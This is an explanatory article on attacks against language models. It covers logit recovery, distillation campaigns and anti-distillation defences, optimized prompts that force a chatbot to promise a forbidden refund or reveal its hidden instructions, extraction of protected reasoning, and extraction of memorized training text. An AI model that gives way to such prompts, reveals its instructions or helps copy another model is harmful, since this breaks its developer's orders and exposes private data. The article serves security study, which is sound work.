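Hiding the log-probabilities completely may still let an attacker recover exact logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so an attacker who measures only gaps can't tell the logits (1, 2, 3, −1) from (11, 12, 13, 9). Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that rounding lets an attacker tell them apart. In the 32-bit format they study, the spacing between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two, so a computer rounds numbers just above 32 twice as coarsely as numbers just below it. An attacker can choose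 biases that push two tokens' logits toward such a boundary and observe which token the model picks. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker needs at most 52 queries to recover the exact logits of both tokens.

Chen and Gong used this method to recover the whole 512-by-64 output matrix of a small model from its choice of tokens alone, though, as before, only up to a change of coordinates. They assume that the service always picks the top token and calculates the same logits each time, which a busy commercial service may not do. As a defence, they propose that the service subtract the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias. This hides the shared amount, but an attacker can still measure the gaps between tokens as long as the service offers logit bias.

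### Copying behavior instead of weights

A competitor may not care about the weights if it can copy what the model does. Carlini and colleagues trace research on model stealing to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, and they use the distinction between accuracy and fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues drew in 2020. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a copy that performs as well as the original on some kind of task, while one who wants fidelity needs a copy that gives the same output as the original for every input, including those the original gets wrong. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time have equal accuracy, but if they make mistakes on different inputs, they agree on only 80% of inputs.

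Carlini and colleagues wanted fidelity and got it for a single layer. Earlier attacks had recovered entire networks almost exactly, but only small ones with ReLUs. Copying by imitation covers the whole model less exactly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. The attacker sends prompts x₁ to x_N to the target M, saves the answers, and trains a new model M′ on them:

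minimize over M′ the sum of loss(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ))

This works with plain text, so hiding logits and log-probabilities doesn't prevent it. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) measures how well a copy reproduces the original's abilities separately from how well it recovers the original's probabilities, because matching the probabilities more closely doesn't necessarily make the copy more capable.

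AI companies call this technique distillation, and in 2026 they accused competitors of using it. In February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24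 hours.

US security agencies widened the accusations in September. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but that model did not come out until September 2025.

All of these figures come from the accusers, and the AI companies among them compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also cites the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. It says it identified the culprits from internet addresses, account data and reports from partners, which outsiders can't check.

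Whether to call this an attack is a separate question. Anthropic itself describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method", which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the use of fraudulent accounts to get around its terms of service and its ban on customers in China. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly separates authorized from adversarial distillation. In its report on Anthropic's accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in July that technology could solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026).

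If permission determines what counts as an attack, Carlini and colleagues' experiment was closer to a security test because OpenAI had approved it, but a stranger who sent the same queries would have been attacking the company. Similarly, whether Goodfellow's photograph of an apple counted as an adversarial example depended on the photographer's purpose.

Companies can try to catch distillers by watching for unusual accounts, but the traffic Anthropic described averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so individual accounts may not stand out. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose making extra accounts less useful. A language model's answers are partly random. In the simplest version of their method, the random numbers depend only on how many requests an account has made, so the tenth request from every account gets the same random numbers.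 If a distiller sends the same question as the tenth request from 100 accounts, all 100 answers are identical. A customer with one account notices no difference, because each request still gets new random numbers.

If a distiller has K accounts and makes T requests from each, the bound on the copy's error normally shrinks like 1/√(KT). Under the simplest version of this defence, the bound shrinks only like 1/√T, so with 100 accounts it is ten times larger. The full version applies the same idea to questions with similar meanings, and its protection depends on how varied the distiller's questions are. In tests with a large open model, copies trained under this defence did worse at mathematics and programming.

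Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

### Why the queries aren't adversarial examples

The random prompts that revealed ada's last layer don't meet even the broad definition of an adversarial example, because the researchers didn't build them to cause a mistake. Their method needs accurate log-probabilities, which is why Boyle and colleagues can defend against it by making the logits slightly wrong. With adversarial examples, the attacker wants errors and the defender tries to prevent them.

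The attack also has no original input and no perturbation to measure. An attacker who changes a stop sign has to consider how the result looks, but Carlini and colleagues could send any text. Dissimilar prompts help because each one should add a new direction to the collected logits, until the number of directions reaches the model's hidden size.

One wrong label is enough to show that an adversarial example has worked, but this attack reveals ada's hidden size only after more than 1,024 prompts. Similarly, Anthropic says of distillation that a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

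### How one attack can supply the other

An attacker can use a copied model as a surrogate for building adversarial examples, as happened with the copy of MetaMind's digit classifier. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which copies of language models were vulnerable to adversarial examples in much the same way as the originals. Fidelity matters more than accuracy here, because the attacker needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original.

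A recovered last layer gives the attacker part of what a white-box attack needs. If w_t and w_y are the rows of W for a target token t and the model's current choice y, then the gap between their logits is

z_t − z_y = (w_t − w_y) · g(p)

In the example with four tokens, the row for the fourth token minus the row for the third is (−4, −2), so moving the hidden state in that direction favors the fourth token over the third. The unknown change of coordinates doesn't affect this, because its effects on the rows and the hidden states cancel out. But the attacker still has to find a prompt that produces such a hidden state, and the hidden state depends on the earlier layers, which are still secret. Carlini and colleagues suggested that knowing the last layer might improve other attacks and left the question to future work.

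An attacker who recovers the last layer has the whole model if the earlier layers are public. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2021 attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on models that combine a public encoder with a private last layer. The attacker can run the encoder to get the exact hidden state for any prompt, so there is no unknown change of coordinates. After recovering the last layer, the attacker can calculate gradients as if the company had published the weights.

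Forced outputs can also help with extraction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get the reasoning out, rather than breaking into a database or defeating encryption. A prompt written to do this is an adversarial example under the broad definition, because it makes the model give an output it should not. The collected outputs can help train a copy of the model.

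In November, OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its own tests had succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also found that smaller models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it, since it often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following orders.

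## Prompts that force a reply and prompts that draw out training text

An attacker can get a language model to reply with a random number the attacker has chosen, or with a page from a novel in its training data. Both attacks make the model produce a particular string, but only the second extracts information stored in the model's weights. The output alone often doesn't show which attack occurred. Zhou and colleagues list eliciting prohibited behavior and extracting data as aims of the same kind of attacker, a user who can only send queries.

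### Forcing a chosen reply

The ostrich attack lowered the loss for a single label. To force a reply from a language model, the attacker lowers the loss for a whole string of tokens t₁ to tₘ:

minimize over x: −[log P(t₁ | c, x) + log P(t₂ | c, x, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | c, x, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)]

Here x stands for the tokens the attacker may choose, and c for the rest of the conversation, such as the developer's instructions. The sum in brackets is the log probability that the model replies with exactly this string, so a lower loss means a more likely reply. Geiping, Shu and colleagues averaged this loss over many conversations when they wanted one prompt to work in all of them (*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, 2024).

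The search is harder for prompts than for images. A pixel value can go from 100 to 101, but no token is a small step away from "cat". The attacker can use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a token's embedding moved slightly, but usually no token has the resulting embedding. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since the 32,000-token vocabulary of LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 family of models, allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens.

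Geiping and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to shortlist replacements. At each step, their program tried 512 prompts, each differing from the current one by a single token, and kept the best. An attack could run for up to 3,000 steps and try 1.5 million prompts.

Even very short prompts give an attacker a lot of control over the next token. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts and searched for up to ten tokens to put before each one that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. They succeeded over 97% of the time on each of three models when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens that were already most likely. For tokens drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, the rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46%.

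The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the real next word is often one that the model already favors. More surprisingly, in the hardest test, the unlikely tokens that Bhargava and colleagues reached didn't need longer prompts than the likely ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These rates are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. But some outputs may be unreachable. For a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, Bhargava and colleagues proved that a prompt of k tokens can't move the output further than a limit proportional to k.

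Their experiments covered only one token of output. Geiping and colleagues used the weights of the smallest LLaMA-2 chatbot to force much longer replies from it, and sampled 50 replies to each prompt.

| Forced behavior | Attacker's tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with a sequence of random numbers | 256 | Every reply |
| Promising a refund, against the developer's instructions | 64 | Every reply |
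| Repeating the developer's hidden instructions | Varied | 63% to 82% of the text, on average |
| Writing without stopping | 64 | 6,019 tokens on average, instead of 128 |

In the refund test, the chatbot worked for a car dealer and had orders never to give a refund. The prompt made it agree to refund $100,000 for a Honda Civic and ask for the customer's bank details. Other prompts made the model name a false president or end the conversation at once. Some consisted entirely of Chinese characters that mean nothing to a Chinese reader, and made the model answer a translation request with a web address. Attackers also use forced replies against safety training. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most models can still produce harmful text under attack.

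Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker needs more tokens to force a longer reply, and that the number may grow faster than in proportion to the reply's length. Their results were noisy and depended on how good the search was, but if the pattern holds, the length of input a model allows limits how much text an attacker can force.

### What the image definition loses in text

Geiping and colleagues call the prompt that forces random numbers an adversarial example in the sense of the 2013 paper, because it would never fool a person and no person could predict what it does. But the 2013 definition also requires a small change to an ordinary input, and a prompt made of 256 optimized tokens is not a slightly changed version of an ordinary prompt.

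Even where an original exists, there is no agreed way to measure the change. The number of changed tokens, the obvious counterpart of a norm on pixels, doesn't reliably reflect how much the meaning changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a single token, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every token is different.

The formula for the narrow definition also requires a true label y, but a request for a poem about rain has no single correct answer. The broad definition requires only a mistake, which makes it easier to apply to text, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake. The refund clearly does, because the developer had forbidden it. It is less clear whether random numbers are the wrong reply to a string of gibberish, because it is unclear what a chatbot should say to one.

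Rando and colleagues explain why researchers mostly stopped limiting the attacker's changes when they moved from images to text. The right answer for an image depends on the image, so researchers limit the norm of the change to keep the attacker from changing that answer. A developer who wants a chatbot never to give certain dangerous instructions wants it to withhold them whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to require that the attacker's prompt resemble an original prompt.

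Without a limit, however, it is unclear which attacks count. If a user types in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user learns nothing new from the reply. Rando and colleagues say there is no clear standard for excluding such trivial cases. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

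All this makes attacks on language models harder to evaluate. For an image classifier, a researcher counts the wrong labels. To decide whether a reply is harmful, researchers often ask another language model, and Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong:

- Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing harmful.
- An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well.
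- A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses.

Human judges without expertise can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Defences are also hard to score, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies change their models without notice, so another team may not be able to repeat a test.

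A failed automated attack is also weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Automated searches found worse failures in image classifiers than people could, so surviving a good search was some evidence of robustness. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. One reason is that a program needs a precise goal, which may not match what the attacker wants. For example, Geiping and colleagues searched for prompts that would make a chatbot unlikely to produce any of a list of stock refusals, and the chatbot still refused, but in imitation Shakespearean English.

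Rando and colleagues also discuss replies to their pessimism from researchers who think the field is at last studying real security instead of a toy problem, and from others who point out that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that the average attack may now fail more often, but see hardly any improvement against the best attacks. They recommend also working on narrow problems with exact rules. Forcing a model to output a fixed string with a fixed number of tokens is one such problem, because anyone can check whether the output matches the string.

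### Passages stored in the weights

Matching strings is also how researchers detect memorization, which is a model's storage of passages from its training data closely enough to reproduce them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two kinds:

- **Discoverable:** the model completes a training passage when given the text that comes before it.
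- **Extractable:** someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output the passage.

The first kind is easier to measure, but the second is closer to what an attacker can do. To compare them, Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and searched the models' training data for every run of 50 tokens in the output. They chose 50 because news articles written after the data was collected never shared a run of more than 25 tokens with it, apart from direct quotations.

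Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output of the nine models with public training data was memorized. From a billion tokens of output per model, this gave between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences. On a set of passages that earlier researchers had tested on GPT-Neo 6B, the two definitions often disagreed:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
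| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random snippets drew out about 36% of the passages that the model could complete, as well as 618 that it had failed to complete. The completion test may have missed those 618 partly because it checked only the model's single most likely reply. The set contains a much larger share of memorized text than ordinary training data, of which many models can complete roughly 1%.

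Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant evidently made the text it had memorized harder to extract but didn't remove it. When Nasr and colleagues asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of its output matched text from the web. With a different kind of prompt, the rate was about 150 times as high, and $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 memorized passages. The longest ran to over 4,000 characters, and some contained people's contact details. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues looked for matches in nine terabytes of public web text and missed any memorized passage that wasn't there. They said the attack didn't work on any other commercial model they had tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

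Averages also hide which texts a model has memorized. Zhao and colleagues note that rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is especially easy to extract. Attackers who poison training data also exploit a model's ability to learn from a small amount of text, but they write that text themselves rather than trying to recover what others wrote.

### What the weights add

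An attacker who sees only the replies has to keep sending the same prompt and wait for the passage to appear. If it appears with probability q each time, independently of the other tries, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q = 0.01, the attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. If q = 0.001, an even chance requires 693 tries. Failures are also weak evidence about rare passages. After 299 straight failures, the attacker can be 95% confident that q is below 1%, but it could still be 0.5% or zero.

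With the weights, the attacker can calculate q exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for passages of 100 tokens, z₁ to z₁₀₀. The first 50 tokens are the prompt, and the model has to produce the other 50:

q = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉)

They ran the model once on the whole passage. At every position, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, so they could multiply the 50 probabilities they needed without generating any text. The result depends on how the model chooses its tokens, and they assumed a common setting in which it picks at random from the 40 most likely.

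Because q is a product of 50 probabilities, it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, q would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorized if q was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

The researchers tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, starting a new passage every ten characters. The table shows how much of a book lies in at least one 50-token stretch with a given q. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

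| Model | Book | q of 1% or more | q of 10% or more | q of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
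| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues argue that this complicates both sides of the copyright lawsuits, because companies can't say that their models store only general patterns, and authors can't assume that a model has memorized their books just because it has memorized someone else's.

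Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it reproduced nearly the whole book almost word for word. The figures above may be weaker evidence of extraction, because anyone who follows the procedure behind them needs the book already, to supply each 50-token prompt.

They also checked that a high q reflects memorization rather than good guessing. In a book published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, they found no passage with a q above 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could complete only four short parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible, that it had probably learned elsewhere.

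### Did the passage come from the prompt?

Geiping and colleagues used one prompt to make LLaMA-2 output a video link that was probably in its training data, and another to make it output a link that was not. They used the same method for both, so making a model output a string from its training data doesn't prove that the model had memorized it.

The simplest case is a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Zhao and colleagues' definition of extraction seems to include this. Under it, an attacker has extracted a training document d if some prompt p makes the model's output similar enough to d, with no restriction on what p may contain. Nasr and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the attacker not have the training data. But that requirement doesn't fit an author who suspects that a model has memorized a book, or an expert testing the claim for a court,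 because both would have the text.

An optimized prompt can contain the passage in a form that nobody would recognize. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys about 15 bits, and a random 15-digit number contains about 50, so four tokens could in principle specify the number. Geiping and colleagues used 256 tokens to force a model to output one. If the model can decode the prompt, it doesn't need to have stored anything about the number.

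Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, therefore compare the lengths of the prompt and the passage. If y is a passage from the training data and x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y when it always picks its most likely token, then:

compression ratio = (number of tokens in y)/(number of tokens in x*)

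Under this definition, a passage is memorized if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the passage. The idea is that such a prompt is unlikely to contain the whole passage, so the rest must come from the model's weights.

A counting argument shows that a prompt shorter than a random string can rarely produce it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ strings of n tokens but only (Vⁿ − 1)/(V − 1) prompts shorter than n tokens. Each prompt produces one output, so these shorter prompts can produce at most one in V − 1 of the strings. With 32,000 tokens, that is about one in 32,000, however good the attacker's search is.

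Ordinary sentences are more predictable than random strings, so a model might produce them from shorter prompts without having memorized them. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B. They found no prompt shorter than the text itself for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training. They did find one for 47% of famous quotations and for some ordinary Wikipedia sentences from the training data.

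The test can also reveal text that a company has tried to hide. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a LLaMA-2 chatbot not to give famous quotations, it refused, but a few optimized tokens still made it produce them. Other researchers had trained a version of the chatbot to forget Harry Potter. It no longer answered questions about the books in English but still answered them in Russian, and nearly as much Harry Potter text passed the test as before the training.

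The method has several weaknesses. The threshold ratio of 1 is somewhat arbitrary. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried requiring the model to compress a passage more than SMAZ, an ordinary program for compressing short texts, and far fewer passages qualified. Rewording the quotations with ChatGPT reduced the share that passed from 47% to 11%, but most of the reworded versions were presumably not in the training data, so even 11% suggests that passages sometimes pass because the model can guess them, without having memorized them. A short prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" also produces a very long output that the model can work out without having memorized it. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with creative works.

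The gradient search can't prove that the prompt it finds is the shortest, so a passage that fails the test may still be memorized. A search without gradients did only slightly worse, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one method, but both methods could miss the same prompts. The gradient search also requires the model's weights, so an author can't run it on a commercial model available only through an API.

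The two tests for memorization can give different results. Cooper and colleagues use a 50-token prompt to draw out a 50-token passage. The ratio is exactly 1, which is too low to pass the ratio test even if the model completes the passage every time. Their evidence comes from controls instead: the prompt doesn't contain the words the model has to produce, and the same procedure finds almost nothing in books that weren't in the model's training data. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* is strong evidence by either standard, because the prompt was only a few words long and couldn't have contained the text.

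| Prompt | Output | Evidence of memorization? | Adversarial example under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to repeat a passage from a book | The passage | No | No |
| 256 optimized tokens | A sequence of random numbers | No | Yes, if the numbers count as a mistake |
| The first few words of *Harry Potter* | Nearly the whole book | Yes | No, if the model's job is to continue texts |
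| A few optimized tokens, after an instruction not to quote | A famous quotation | Yes | Yes |

Another way to rule out a hidden copy of the secret in the prompt is to fix the prompt before choosing the secret. Geiping and colleagues did this with prompts that made a chatbot repeat its developer's instructions. They optimized each prompt on one collection of instructions and tested it on others, so it couldn't contain the text that came out. The secret was in the conversation, not the weights, so the attack isn't evidence of memorization. But it is both an adversarial example and an extraction attack, because it forced the chatbot to break an explicit order not to reveal its instructions, and the attacker learned something new.
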